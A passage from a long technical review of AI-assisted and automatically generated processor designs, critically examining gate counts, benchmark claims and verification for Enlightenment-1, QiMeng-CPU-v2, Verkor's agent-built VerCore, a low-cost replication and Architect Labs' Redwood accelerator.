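More chip area allowed more ambitious designs. Cyberrio, a RISC-V processor from the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute, took second place in the first Efabless contest, according to SemiWiki. Tan (2024) describes it as one of the earliest attempts to create a RISC-V processor from scratch with a language model, and GPT-4 contributed to its specification, code and verification. Using RISC-V makes the processor more practical because software for it already exists, but it also makes the model's contribution harder to judge. Pearce told Efabless that QTcore-C1 had a new instruction set because GPT-4 might otherwise have reproduced one of the many RISC-V or MIPS processors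 available online.

The third-place design in a second contest, held later in 2023, added basic vector instructions to an existing processor. Its creator, William Salcedo, used GPT-4 as a programming partner while deciding on the microarchitecture. Efabless committed to manufacturing the top three designs.

All these projects used language models to write code that people could read and correct. Enlightenment-1, a far larger processor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences group that same year, came from a method that generated circuits without a language model.

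## Enlightenment-1 and QiMeng-CPU-v2, generated from input-output examples

The Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences generated Enlightenment-1 and its successor, QiMeng-CPU-v2, with a search method that builds a circuit from examples of correct behaviour. No language model designed either processor. *QiMeng* (2025), the institute's overview of its work on automated chip design, confirms that the institute did not use its own chip-design language model for them. They matter here mainly for their reported size, about 4 million gates for Enlightenment-1 and 17 million for QiMeng-CPU-v2.

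Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023) presented Enlightenment-1 in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, a month after *Chip-Chat* appeared. They had sent the design to the factory in December 2021, before GPT-4 existed.

### How examples become gates

Apart from its registers, a simple processor core is a fixed function that computes the registers' next contents from their current contents and the current instruction. For Enlightenment-1, this function has 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits. Nobody could list all 2^1798 possible inputs, so the researchers sampled fewer than 2^40 (about a trillion) of them.

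For each output bit, the program first guesses that the bit is always 0 or always 1, and checks the guess against the samples. If any sample contradicts the guess, the program picks one input bit, splits the problem into two cases, and guesses again for each. It repeats this wherever a guess fails, and merges branches that behave identically on every sample. The researchers call the resulting graph a Binary Speculation Diagram (BSD). They prove that a split never lowers the diagram's accuracy, and that a fully expanded diagram is exact. In practice the program stops when the circuit passes its tests, which for Enlightenment-1 meant fewer than one error in ten trillion.

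Each split becomes a selector circuit that passes on one of two results depending on an input bit. A plain selector takes about four gates (an inverter, two ANDs and an OR). Cheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, whose diagram has 139 nodes, or about 556 gates at four per node. A textbook adder needs about 40 because it computes each carry once and passes it to the next position, whereas a node in the diagram can only test one of the original input bits. Synthesis software can remove some of the excess gates later.

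### Five hours for the core

The program generated the core in less than five hours on 68 servers. The researchers had the chip made on a 65 nm process, and it runs at 300 MHz. It booted Linux 5.15 and ran programs from SPEC CINT2000, a standard benchmark suite. This is much stronger evidence of correctness than exists for QTcore-A1.

*Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* (2024), the later conference paper on Enlightenment-1, reports that people took about 5,000 working hours to design an equivalent core, and that the method was therefore about 1,000 times faster. At 160 hours a month, 5,000 hours is about 31 person-months, which is plausible next to the 42 that Bazeghi and colleagues recorded for Leon3. But the speed comparison sets human labour against the running time of a server cluster. It also leaves out the years people had already put into the examples.

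The input-output examples came from a functional simulator or an existing processor with the same instruction set, and from test programs that engineers had written for conventional verification. The method therefore needs something that already behaves like the finished processor. People also chose the instruction set and decided which registers the function could read and write. The chip's clock generator, Ethernet controller and memory-card controller are not part of the generated core, and the five-hour figure excludes them and the physical layout.

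The researchers also generated a version with a two-stage pipeline that could run at 600 MHz. To do this, they had to supply additional internal signals from an existing pipelined design, so the pipeline did not originate with the program.

### The gate count against the Intel 80486SX

The conference paper reports that Enlightenment-1 has 4,272,680 gates and performs comparably to Intel's 80486SX, a 1991 processor for inexpensive personal computers. *Intel 486SX Microprocessor*, by Alvarado, Fellers and Davidson, lists 1.185 million transistors for the original version of the Intel chip. At four transistors per gate, that is about 296,000 gates, so the generated processor appears to need about 14 times as many gates for similar performance.

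However, the original 80486SX was a full 486 with its floating-point unit switched off. The caption on an Intel die photograph at the Computer History Museum gives almost the same count for the full chip, 1,180,235 transistors. A 1992 version without the unit had 900,000 transistors, equivalent to 225,000 gates, which raises the ratio to 19.

The 486's 900,000 transistors include an 8 KB cache. At six transistors per bit, the cache's data cells alone use about 393,000, which leaves 507,000 transistors, or 127,000 gates, for everything else. Enlightenment-1's core almost certainly has no cache, because its registers cover only 4% of its area, enough for roughly 1,600 flip-flops. The 32 registers of RISC-V need about 1,000 of these, and even a 1 KB cache would have to store more than 8,000 bits. Without the 486's cache, the ratio is 34.

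Yet 4.27 million gates could not fit into Enlightenment-1's core. Cheng and colleagues give its area as 275,934 square micrometres, which would leave 0.065 square micrometres for each gate. *A near-threshold RISC-V core with DSP extensions for scalable IoT Endpoint Devices* (2016) describes a core that engineers designed for another 65 nm process. That core has 46,900 gate equivalents in 0.068 square millimetres, or 1.45 square micrometres each. At that density, Enlightenment-1 would have about 190,000 gate equivalents, less than a twentieth of the reported count.

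The researchers probably counted the gates before optimisation. Their method produces a netlist of generic gates, which commercial software then simplifies and maps to the factory's real cells. They also say the diagram has about a million nodes, which at four gates per node comes close to the published gate count.

| What is compared | Enlightenment-1 | 80486SX | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gates against all transistors of the 1991 version | 4.27 million | 296,000 | 14 |
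| The same, against the 1992 version without a floating-point unit | 4.27 million | 225,000 | 19 |
| The same, without the 486's cache | 4.27 million | 127,000 | 34 |
| Gates estimated from area, against the 1992 version without its cache | 190,000 | 127,000 | 1.5 |

The last row is the best estimate for the manufactured circuits, though a rough one. Some of the 486's remaining transistors store microcode, the built-in sequences of steps for its more complicated instructions, so it has somewhat less logic than the table's figure. But the 486 also decodes those instructions and multiplies and divides in hardware, whereas Enlightenment-1 implements only RISC-V's basic integer instructions and an extension for sharing memory safely between programs, and leaves multiplication to software.

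The 65 nm core from 2016 is a better comparison because it also uses RISC-V. Enlightenment-1 is about four times as large, even though the 2016 core has a multiplier. Some of the difference may come from circuits that Linux needs and a microcontroller can omit, but the generated design is clearly not compact.

The claim of equal performance is also weaker than it sounds, because it is based on Dhrystone, a small benchmark from 1984 that repeats a short sequence of integer and text operations. Enlightenment-1 completes about 16,200 repetitions per second. Intel's figures for the 486 at its 1989 launch were 37,000 to 49,000 per second at 25 to 33 MHz, although Dhrystone scores depend heavily on the compiler.

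At 300 MHz, 16,200 repetitions per second means about 18,500 clock cycles per repetition. Each repetition takes roughly 300 instructions, so the processor spends about 60 cycles on each instruction, most likely because it has no cache and must repeatedly wait for external memory. The 486SX needed far fewer cycles per instruction, so the two designs differ greatly despite their similar scores.

### QiMeng-CPU-v2 and the Cortex-A53

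Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the successor in *QiMeng-CPU-v2*. They started from an automatically generated core that handles one instruction at a time and made it superscalar by adding execution units and a predictor. The finished processor has four arithmetic units.

When an instruction needs the result of the one before it, the predictor predicts that result early, so the two instructions can run at the same time. This idea, called value prediction, dates from 1996. Cheng and colleagues divided the predictor into three parts, one each for values from memory, the next instruction address and the general-purpose registers, and gave each part a 2 KB buffer. A search program then chose which values to keep in the buffers, and the BSD method generated the logic that uses them.

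Unlike Zen 6, QiMeng-CPU-v2 cannot recover from a wrong guess, so a single wrong value would corrupt the program. Its predictor supplies only values that are certain to be right, which the researchers check with a solver, software that can prove logical statements. Otherwise, the instruction waits. The predictor covers about 70% of the values that instructions would otherwise wait for, compared with 75% for a human-designed predictor for the same architecture.

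In simulation, QiMeng-CPU-v2 completed 6.29 million Dhrystone repetitions per second, about 380 times Enlightenment-1's score. Nearly all of the gain came from the memory predictor, which in effect does the job of the cache that Enlightenment-1 lacked. When Cheng and colleagues tested the three predictors separately, the memory predictor raised the score from 16,220, the same as Enlightenment-1's, to 3.99 million. The register and instruction-address predictors added 5% and 3%. The four arithmetic units can make the processor at most four times as fast.

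The score warrants caution because it depended heavily on buffer size. With 1 KB per predictor, performance was 7.7 times that of a version without buffers. With 2 KB it was 142 times, and with 4 KB it was 143 times, probably because Dhrystone's data just fit into 2 KB. A program that uses more data could run much more slowly.

This one benchmark is also the basis for the claim that QiMeng-CPU-v2 matches Arm's Cortex-A53, a core used in many 2010s smartphones. The Cortex-A53 is a 64-bit design that can start two instructions per cycle. It has caches, a floating-point unit and vector instructions, while QiMeng-CPU-v2 is a 32-bit processor with the same limited instruction set as Enlightenment-1.

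On an FPGA, the processor averaged 2.3 cycles per instruction, although it is designed to run several instructions per cycle. This raises further doubts about the simulated score, which corresponds to about 1.9 billion instructions per second. At 2.3 cycles per instruction, that rate would require a clock above 4 GHz, which is not realistic for a core like this at 28 nm. The score must therefore be based on far fewer cycles per instruction than the processor needed on the FPGA.

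The FPGA tests are better evidence that the design works. QiMeng-CPU-v2 ran Linux and SPEC benchmarks on an FPGA and executed more than a trillion instructions correctly. In May 2025 the researchers were preparing it for manufacture on a 28 nm process but did not yet have a chip.

QiMeng-CPU-v2's reported 17 million gates have the same problem as Enlightenment-1's 4 million. The layout covers 798,526 square micrometres, and a NAND gate at 28 nm takes up roughly half a square micrometre, so the processor has about 1.6 million gate equivalents. That is still large for what it does. *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores* (2025) describes extending CVA6, a RISC-V core that starts one instruction at a time, to start two. The parts that fetch, decode, issue and execute integer instructions grew from 217,000 to 323,000 gate equivalents in total. The whole of QiMeng-CPU-v2 is about five times the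 size of those enlarged parts.

### Size without structure

In a conventional design, more logic usually means that engineers had more to specify and check. With the BSD method, however, a program can add a million gates without anyone having to understand them. One output bit of Enlightenment-1 used 33,224 gates before optimisation, almost three times as many as the smallest Arm Cortex-M0. Counting only distinct logic does not give a better measure of design work, because the generated circuit has no separately designed blocks.

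Cheng, Jin and colleagues found recognisable parts in the finished diagram, including an instruction decoder and an arithmetic unit. The program found a way to divide up the logic, but people had fixed the architecture in advance. The instruction, the program counter and the registers were already separate inputs to the function, and all the examples came from machines built to the von Neumann architecture, the general plan of most modern computers. The researchers nonetheless present the result as the program's discovery of that architecture.

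Raw gate counts also distort comparisons between AI-made chips. The group's overview lists 4 million gates for Enlightenment-1 and 999 for QTcore-A1, a ratio of more than 4,000. In gate equivalents, Enlightenment-1 is estimated at 190,000 and QTcore-A1 at 3,000 to 4,000, a ratio of about 50 to 60.

*QiMeng* proposes that a language model write the hardware code for each module of a processor, and that the BSD method then find and repair the errors. CodeV-R1, one of the group's models, wrote correct code on the first attempt 72.9% of the time on RTLLM v2, a set of small circuit-design tasks.

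## VerCore, a RISC-V core built by an agent in 12 hours

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, designed VerCore from a 219-word specification in English, whereas Enlightenment-1 and QiMeng-CPU-v2 were derived from recorded examples of a working processor's behaviour. The agent followed the steps of a conventional chip project and produced Verilog code, tests and a finished layout in 12 hours. Verkor published the result in March 2026 and believes VerCore is the first complete CPU that an agent has taken from specification to layout. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) dates the work to about December 2025, so VerCore reflects the language models of that time.

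TechSpot describes Design Conductor as a harness, software that directs existing language models towards a goal and restricts what they do. The harness gives the models their tasks and keeps a record from one session to the next, because a chip project produces far more text than a model can take in at once. Verkor did not disclose which models it used.

### What the 219 words fixed in advance

*An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints the requirements in full. VerCore had to execute RV32I, RISC-V's basic set of 32-bit integer instructions, and Zmmul, an extension that adds multiplication but not division. Besides the five-stage, in-order pipeline, Verkor's engineers required flip-flops for the registers, the open-source OpenROAD tools for the layout and ASAP7 as the PDK. They ruled out compressed instructions, which are 16-bit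 forms that save program memory but complicate fetching and decoding.

They also set numerical targets: an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, a clock speed of 1.6 GHz and the highest possible CoreMark score. Without the limit on cycles, the agent sometimes produced a core that handled branches badly and was slow at forwarding, which means passing a result straight to the next instruction before it reaches the register file. With the limit in place, the agent added a cycle counter to its test code and checked its work against the limit.

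A compiler engineer writing on LessWrong warns that the requirements are less simple than they look, and asks whether readers would have thought of that line themselves. Whoever wrote the line knew where a careless five-stage design loses time.

### Proposal, tests and traces

Design Conductor wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, and then wrote the RTL and tests for the individual modules. Once the modules worked, it tested whether the assembled core ran programs correctly by comparing it with Spike, the RISC-V reference simulator. Spike executes instructions one at a time, so it has no pipeline that could introduce errors. The core and Spike run the same program, and the instructions they complete should match.

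One of the bugs concerned jumps. A pipelined core fetches the next instruction in memory before it has worked out that the current one is a jump. It then has to flush the unwanted instruction, so that it passes through the remaining stages without any effect. An early version of VerCore failed to do this. With invented addresses, such a bug looks like this:

| Instruction completed | Spike | Core with the bug |
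|---|---|---|
| First | 100: jump to 200 | 100: jump to 200 |
| Second | 200: x5 = x6 + x7 | 104: x8 = x8 + 1 |
| Third | 204: store x5 | 200: x5 = x6 + x7 |

The two lists differ from the second entry onwards, which shows when the fault occurred but not why. To find the cause, the agent examined waveforms, which record how signals in the circuit change from one clock cycle to the next. A waveform around the jump shows whether the core raised its flush signal and whether the stage holding the unwanted instruction responded.

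A test that checked only the program's final answer could miss this bug. In the example, the extra instruction changes x8, but the answer is still right if the program never reads x8 again. Comparing every instruction catches the error even then. During the QTcore-A1 project, Pearce ran the test programs and described the faults to GPT-4. Design Conductor ran test programs, found the faults and repaired them without an engineer in between.

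### Rewriting the core for speed

A core that computes correctly may still be too slow, so the agent spent part of its 12 hours rewriting the design to shorten its slowest paths. It had to decide when the core should settle branches. Settling a branch one stage earlier wastes one cycle instead of two when the core fetches the wrong instruction, but it adds a comparison to an already crowded cycle.

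Suppose one instruction in five is a branch, the program takes 60% of its branches, and nothing else delays the pipeline. The core then averages 1.24 cycles per instruction with a two-cycle penalty and 1.12 with a one-cycle penalty. Deciding branches earlier therefore makes the core faster as long as it lowers the clock rate by less than about 10%. An experienced architect might guess whether it would, but Design Conductor wrote both versions in full, took each through to layout, and found that the one-cycle version could meet the target clock rate.

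Verkor compares this choice to a rediscovery of the original MIPS processor of the 1980s, which also had a five-stage pipeline and a one-cycle branch penalty. But that pipeline is the standard example in computer architecture textbooks, so it probably appeared many times in the models' training data. The agent also used known techniques for the multiplier. Verkor gave no instructions for building one, and the agent made a good choice, a Booth-Wallace design, and got it to work at 2.57 GHz as a standalone block. Booth's method, from 1951, roughly halves the number of rows that a multiplier must add up, from 32 to 17 for 32-bit numbers. Wallace's, from 1964, adds the rows in groups of three, so 17 rows shrink to two in six steps.

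The final layout reached 1.48 GHz, about 7% below VerCore's 1.6 GHz target. Each cycle takes 676 picoseconds instead of 625.

Verkor openly described the models' mistakes. They often wrote forwarding logic with paths that were much too long, and noticed only when the timing reports came back. Once, the agent responded to a timing failure by trying to deepen the pipeline, a major change, before looking for a simpler explanation. The models also tended to read Verilog as if it were ordinary software, in which lines run one after another. The agent once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. But line count is a poor guide to speed, because a single line that multiplies two 32-bit numbers describes thousands of gates, while a hundred lines that rename signals describe only wires.

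These mistakes did not reach the final design because the layout tools kept reporting the true timing, but they added to the run's time and cost. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* quotes Verkor's figure for the run's usage, "many tens of billions of tokens" (the fragments of text that models read and write). Fifty billion tokens in 12 hours would be more than a million per second, which is possible only with many sessions running in parallel.

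### An estimated 48,000 gate equivalents

VerCore's reported area is 2,809 square micrometres, without caches. The square containing the layout covers about 4,900, so the reported figure is probably the area of the cells alone.

The smallest two-input NAND gate in the ASAP7 library is 0.216 micrometres wide and 0.27 high, or about 0.058 square micrometres. Dividing the core's 2,809 square micrometres by that area gives roughly 48,000 gate equivalents, or about 190,000 transistors. This estimate would be too high if the core's area includes empty space between cells.

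The VerCore estimate can be checked against Hsu's five-stage RISC-V core, which was also built by an agent and laid out in ASAP7. Hsu's core has 12,621 cells, of which 1,607 are flip-flops. At five gate equivalents per flip-flop and two to three for each of the other cells, the core totals 30,000 to 41,000 gate equivalents. It has no multiplier, and a fast 32-bit one would add perhaps 5,000 to 10,000, bringing the total to about 35,000 to 51,000. The estimate for VerCore is near the top of that range.

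VerCore has 48,000 gate equivalents, at least 12 times as many as QTcore-A1 and about a quarter as many as Enlightenment-1, even though Enlightenment-1 has no multiplier. The 65 nm RISC-V core from 2016, which engineers designed, is nearly the same size as VerCore, at 46,900. VerCore is therefore the size of an ordinary small embedded core, without the excess gates of the circuits that the Chinese Academy of Sciences generated.

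### CoreMark and the Celeron

VerCore scored 3,261 on CoreMark, which measures how many times per second a processor completes a fixed set of tasks. At 1.48 GHz, each repetition takes about 454,000 cycles. EEMBC's rules require a run of at least ten seconds, or nearly 15 billion cycles for VerCore. Simulating that many cycles would take a very long time, so Verkor most likely counted the cycles in a shorter run and calculated the score from that count and the layout's clock rate.

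Verkor describes VerCore's CoreMark score as roughly equal to that of an Intel Celeron SU2300 "from mid-2011". TechSpot and Tom's Hardware repeated the date, but Intel launched that chip in September 2009. The choice of benchmark matters more than the date. The SU2300 has two 64-bit out-of-order cores, floating-point units and a megabyte of level-2 cache, and CoreMark uses little besides one core's integer units.

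Dividing each score by the clock rate shows how much work a core does per cycle. The figures for Arm's cores come from Arm and are rounded.

| Core | Pipeline | CoreMark per MHz |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 5 stages, in order | 2.2 |
| Arm Cortex-M0 | 3 stages, in order | 2.3 |
| Arm Cortex-M0+ | 2 stages, in order | 2.5 |
| Arm Cortex-M3 | 3 stages, in order | 3.3 |
| Intel Celeron SU2300 (score implied by Verkor's comparison) | Out of order | 2.7 |

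The Celeron's 2.7 looks too low. A core that can start several instructions per cycle should not do less per cycle than a Cortex-M3, a microcontroller core that starts only one. The score behind the comparison probably came from an old compiler or modest settings. A reader of Tom's Hardware raised the same doubt and suggested Intel's first Atom, a much simpler in-order chip, as a better match.

VerCore does slightly less work per cycle than Arm's smallest cores but has a much higher clock rate. At 133 MHz, one core of the RP2040 microcontroller would score about 330, a tenth of VerCore's result. However, VerCore's clock rate is a prediction based on ASAP7, whereas the RP2040 is a chip already on sale.

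The score also depends on the assumption that memory is extremely fast. Under Verkor's requirements, the core's signals to its caches had to be ready 20% of the way into each cycle, and the agent could assume that the caches would respond by 70%. A cache would therefore have half a cycle, about 340 picoseconds, to look up an address and return the data. AMD's recent Zen cores allow four cycles for this, or about 800 picoseconds at 5 GHz. Verkor's requirements also do not mention any signal that a cache could use to make the core wait for data the cache does not hold. Design Conductor did not have to design a cache that met these terms, which would be hard. If each load took one extra cycle and one instruction in five were a load, an average of 1.5 cycles per instruction would rise to 1.7, and the score would fall by about 12%.

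### "Linux-capable"

Krishna and colleagues call VerCore "Linux-capable", but the listed features don't support this in the usual sense. Standard Linux gives each program its own protected memory, which requires a processor with a memory management unit and a supervisor mode reserved for the operating system. The processor also needs control registers, and timer interrupts so that the operating system can pause one program and run another.

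VLSI Solution's *VSRV1*, a simple 32-bit RISC-V core that runs Linux, includes division, control register instructions and the supervisor extension. Verkor asked for none of these in VerCore. Its requirements specify only a clock and a reset signal besides the two cache interfaces, so the core has no input for timer interrupts.

According to Tom's Hardware, Verkor says VerCore can run a variant of uClinux in simulation. uClinux is a version of Linux for processors without memory management, so any program can overwrite another's data. Even uClinux normally relies on timer interrupts and control registers, so either Verkor's engineers modified the software considerably or the version of VerCore that ran it had more features than the published requirements. Enlightenment-1 went further, booting Linux 5.15 as a manufactured chip.

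### The claim about larger processors

Verkor says that Design Conductor also fixed functional and timing problems in the code for a 13-stage out-of-order processor, as it had in VerCore, and that it can handle codebases with millions of lines of Verilog without particular difficulty. This would be a far more important result than VerCore, because a 13-stage out-of-order core needs most of the mechanisms found in Arbel or Zen 6.

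Verkor's only evidence is a short statement, which doesn't include the processor's name, a description of any of the bugs, or the clock rates before and after. Repairing existing code also differs from designing it, because the architecture, the module boundaries and usually the tests already exist. The claim is plausible for individual repairs, but it is not evidence that the agent could have designed the processor.

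Verkor says the system needs architects experienced in the particular type of design to get good results, and estimates that taking a design to a production-ready chip would require five to ten experts. Tom's Hardware adds that the computing effort grows faster than the complexity of the design. These limits are somewhat at odds with Verkor's forecast that teams with such tools will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months.

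### A similar core for under ten dollars

Hsu tested whether one person could match VerCore's clock rate with publicly available models, and largely succeeded. Four runs with Anthropic's Claude models took 2 hours 34 minutes in total and cost $9.80 in tokens.

The first run produced the 130 nm core, which executes each instruction in a single long cycle. In the second, the agent built a core with five pipeline stages and forwarding, written as a single Verilog module of 742 lines. The third run used the same code on ASAP7 and reached 1.50 GHz at the first attempt. The fourth had a target cycle of 640 picoseconds and missed it by less than 7, which still allows 1.55 GHz. The slowest path ran through the forwarding logic, which had also caused problems for Verkor's agent.

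Hsu checked the simple core against the Spike simulator on 40 standard test programs. Spike executed exactly 4,991 more instructions than the core in every test, which Hsu attributes to the simulator's communication with its host computer. A constant difference doesn't prove that both executed the same instructions, although the tests also check their own results. The pipelined core then completed the same sequence of instructions as the simple one in all 40 tests, both as RTL and as a netlist of gates after layout.

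The two projects are not equivalent. Hsu's core lacks a multiplier and loses two cycles on a taken branch, and Hsu reports no CoreMark score for it. Each result comes from a single run. Hsu also reports that an earlier set of ten runs averaged 2.8 bugs per run, all of which the agent fixed on the way to a clean layout. Still, Hsu's result suggests that a clock rate near 1.5 GHz is due more to ASAP7 and the OpenROAD tools than to Verkor's harness. Verkor's much larger effort added the multiplier, the shorter branch penalty and a search through several variants.

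Hsu puts the difference in token use at about four orders of magnitude, but it is closer to three, since 50 billion tokens is 2,000 times Hsu's own count of 25 million. At Hsu's average price of about 39 cents per million, 50 billion tokens would cost around $20,000. This is a rough estimate of Verkor's costs, and the true figure could be several times higher because Verkor may have used more expensive models. A reader of Tom's Hardware suggested that 100 billion tokens might have cost up to $60 million, based on the highest price for newly written text. But about 98% of the tokens in Hsu's runs were earlier text that the models read again, which is far cheaper.

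### Criticism and the second version

Many practitioners were unimpressed by the choice of processor. One Tom's Hardware reader who designs chips wrote that one or two people could take a core of this size up to the layout stage. Another proposed copying a 20-year-old design instead. Krishna and colleagues report a more serious objection from within the industry, that public RISC-V cores were probably in the models' training data and made the task easier.

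Such cores are easy to find. Tokyo Tech has published a five-stage RV32I core in Verilog, with branch prediction and several optimisations for clock rate. Darklife offers another RISC-V core and says its first version took one night to write. The OpenROAD tools come with a 32-bit RISC-V design configured for ASAP7, and Hsu's agent used that design's settings as a template. Verkor had told its own agent to use the same tools.

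Krishna and colleagues call the objection "specious". It seems right about the microarchitecture, because five-stage RISC-V cores are probably the most widely published processors, and a model that has seen dozens of them doesn't need to invent one. The objection is weaker for the rest of the work. A public core doesn't include a fix for a bug the agent has just introduced, and copying one doesn't make its slowest path meet a given clock rate. Krishna and colleagues concede a related point when they write that the first Design Conductor was more a "highly skilled and inexhaustible implementer" than a designer.

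Outsiders could have settled some of these questions by examining VerCore's code. Verkor planned to release the RTL and build scripts by the end of April 2026, and to demonstrate VerCore on an FPGA at the Design Automation Conference, which NVIDIA lists for 26 to 29 July in Long Beach. By early December, neither the files nor an account of the demonstration was easy to find. The May paper on the second version lists no VerCore repository in its references.

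That second version, built on models released in April 2026, is a stronger reply to the training-data objection. Its main result is VerTQ, an accelerator for the step in which a language model refers back to earlier text. It uses TurboQuant, a compression method from Google, to shrink the stored data by a factor of 4.3. Krishna and colleagues know of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant that the models could have copied. The agent worked from Google's paper and a software version, and Verkor largely left the chip's structure and interfaces to it. The job took 80 hours and used 12 times as many tokens as VerCore.

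VerTQ contains 5,129 arithmetic units, but many are copies. A version with one attention pipeline needs about 500,000 lookup tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA, and the version with eight needs 1.9 million. Verkor also told the agent to leave out all error handling. The design has an FPGA layout at 125 MHz, and the reported tests ran in simulation. The fullest test covered all 36 layers of a small language model but used only 64 tokens of text because simulation was slow. Krishna and colleagues say they would test 32,000 tokens with better equipment.

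Verification and timing closure used the most tokens in the second version's projects. A floating-point adder with 437 lookup tables cost twice as much as VerCore, largely because the agent tested it with 918,000 sets of inputs. The agent still proposed elaborate changes to the RTL when a small change to a layout script would have been enough, and it still sometimes set itself clock targets that were too high. The main bottleneck had become the time people needed to review its work.

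## Redwood and Frostbite, an accelerator and a CPU from one startup

Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, announced two AI-made designs in 2026 that go beyond a single small core. Redwood, announced in August, is an accelerator for running language models on robots and drones. Frostbite, announced in November, is a processor with a new instruction set. The startup wants to let any company design its own AI chips, and it raised $24 million from investors in June, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. Architect Labs has not had either design manufactured, and nearly all the published figures come from the company.

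### A human architecture and a two-week run

Two people wrote Redwood's architectural specification. *Redwood* (2026) reports that Architect Labs' system generated the rest in less than two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification. Its output included the RTL, a performance model, test environments, formal proofs, firmware (the chip's built-in control software) and kernels. A formal proof shows that a stated property holds in every state a circuit can reach, whereas tests cover only the states they visit. Kernels are small programs that each perform one operation of an AI model, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular chip.

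This was a broader task than VerCore because it included software. RISC-V already had compilers, so Verkor's agent only had to design the hardware. A new accelerator can't run a model until someone writes kernels for it, and those kernels must match the circuit in details such as where each number is stored in memory. Architect Labs' system designed the circuit and wrote the kernels, so it could change either to suit the other.

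People still chose Redwood's architecture. Architect Labs' later post, *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), describes Redwood as a demonstration of what the startup's system could do "given an architecture". The two weeks also exclude the time the architects spent on the specification.

Redwood is a grid of matrix engines and vector engines that exchange data over a dedicated on-chip network, according to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), which follows the startup's announcement. Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying its weights, the numbers fixed during training, by numbers that represent the current text. Matrix engines suit these multiplications, and vector engines suit the steps in between, such as rescaling a row of results. The chip also handles attention, manages the stored data about earlier text, and converts numbers to shorter formats as it runs. It does all this without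 a host processor directing it.

The announcement's list of key statistics leaves out the number of engines, the amount of on-chip memory and the area. But the model's weights are too large to fit on the chip, so Redwood must depend on external memory. A model with 3 billion four-bit weights takes up 1.5 GB. At six transistors per bit, storing that on the chip would take 72 billion transistors, about two and a half times as many as NVIDIA put on its largest 8 nm graphics chip.

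Architect Labs reports more than 95% code and functional coverage for every block. The same system wrote both the circuits and the tests, as GPT-4 did for the faulty dice roller, so coverage alone doesn't show the results were right. But Redwood has also run complete language models, and engineers can compare their output with that of the same models on other hardware. The startup says it found no hardware bugs when moving the design from simulation to the FPGA.

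It also says that the system can regenerate, verify and redeploy the hardware within 48 hours of a specification change, except in whole-chip runs, where the EDA tools themselves take longer. This speed may be more useful to a customer than the original two weeks, because AI models change faster than chips do.

*Redwood* also describes an early step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Qwen, an open-weight language model running on the accelerator, suggested improvements to Redwood's timing and kernels. But Qwen would presumably have made similar suggestions if it had run on any other hardware.

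### Llama and Qwen on an FPGA

Redwood Nano, the version that works today, runs at 250 MHz on a Versal, a large AMD FPGA. It runs Llama and Qwen models with several billion weights for one user at a time. Architect Labs says it demonstrated this live at the 2026 Design Automation Conference.

This is stronger evidence than Verkor published for its attention accelerator VerTQ, whose reported tests ran in simulation. Redwood Nano runs every step of a model fast enough to respond in real time, so it gets through far more clock cycles than a simulator could, including long waits for external memory.

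A Versal already contains memory controllers and an on-chip network that AMD designed and tested. Redwood Nano probably uses AMD's memory controllers, since building one from reprogrammable logic would be slower and harder. To manufacture Redwood as its own chip, Architect Labs would need an equivalent controller for the chosen process, most likely a licensed one.

### Projecting Redwood to 8 nm

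Architect Labs compared Redwood with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras whose processor is made on Samsung's 8 nm process. The startup projects that Redwood, if made on that process, would run the same models with 1.75 times the throughput and 1.9 times less power. It reports 3.4 times the performance per watt, slightly more than the 3.3 those two figures give when multiplied, probably because it multiplied before rounding.

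According to R&D World, Architect Labs measured the Jetson for the comparison but modelled the 8 nm Redwood, using measurements from the FPGA to calibrate the estimate.

An FPGA gives a good count of the clock cycles a task needs. For example, if the accelerator takes 20 million cycles to produce one token, it produces 12.5 tokens per second at 250 MHz. If a manufactured version ran at 1 GHz and still needed 20 million cycles, it would produce 50 tokens per second.

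But the number of cycles would probably rise, because external memory doesn't speed up with the chip. A 100-nanosecond wait lasts 25 cycles at 250 MHz and 100 cycles at 1 GHz. The projection's accuracy therefore depends on how well it models the memory.

Memory also limits the Jetson. With one user, a chip must read nearly all the weights for every token. The original Orin Nano can read 68 GB per second, so it cannot exceed about 45 tokens per second on a model with 1.5 GB of weights, however fast it does the arithmetic. A 1.75x lead could come from faster memory, more compact weights or better use of the same memory. The abstract of *Redwood* doesn't specify how much each contributed. A lead from faster memory would be weak evidence that an AI-made design is good, since anyone can buy faster memory.

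Power is harder to project. A circuit on an FPGA typically draws around ten times as much power as the same circuit on a dedicated chip, so the startup had to estimate how much energy the 8 nm gates and wires would use. The result also depends on which components each power figure includes. A measurement of a whole Jetson module covers its memory, its voltage regulators and processor cores that do little during the test. If the Redwood estimate covers only the accelerator, part of the 1.9 comes from leaving out those other components.

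The choice of Jetson settings could matter almost as much. R&D World reports that a software upgrade sold as Super raised the module's peak AI performance from 40 to 67 trillion operations per second, a factor of 1.7. That is nearly the same as Redwood's projected lead in throughput. The abstract doesn't specify which setting Architect Labs used.

NVIDIA has since announced a successor to the Jetson Orin Nano, which *Nvidia doubles compute for entry-level edge robotics with Jetson Orin Nano 2* (Dotson, 2026) covered two days before the Redwood announcement. NVIDIA promises twice the inference performance of the Super version, or 40% less power at equal performance, with availability in the first half of 2027. If Architect Labs used the Super setting, the new module would be slightly faster than the projected Redwood. Redwood could still be more efficient if its estimates hold, with 3.4 times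 the old module's efficiency compared with about 1.7 times for the new module.

### What the Jetson has and Redwood lacks

The Jetson Orin Nano is a complete computer. Its chip has six 64-bit out-of-order Arm cores, which run Linux and whatever programs the customer writes. Its graphics processor has 1,024 arithmetic units for general parallel work and 32 units for matrices, so it can run a language model, process images or simulate a robot's movements. The chip also decodes video and connects to cameras, displays, USB devices and networks.

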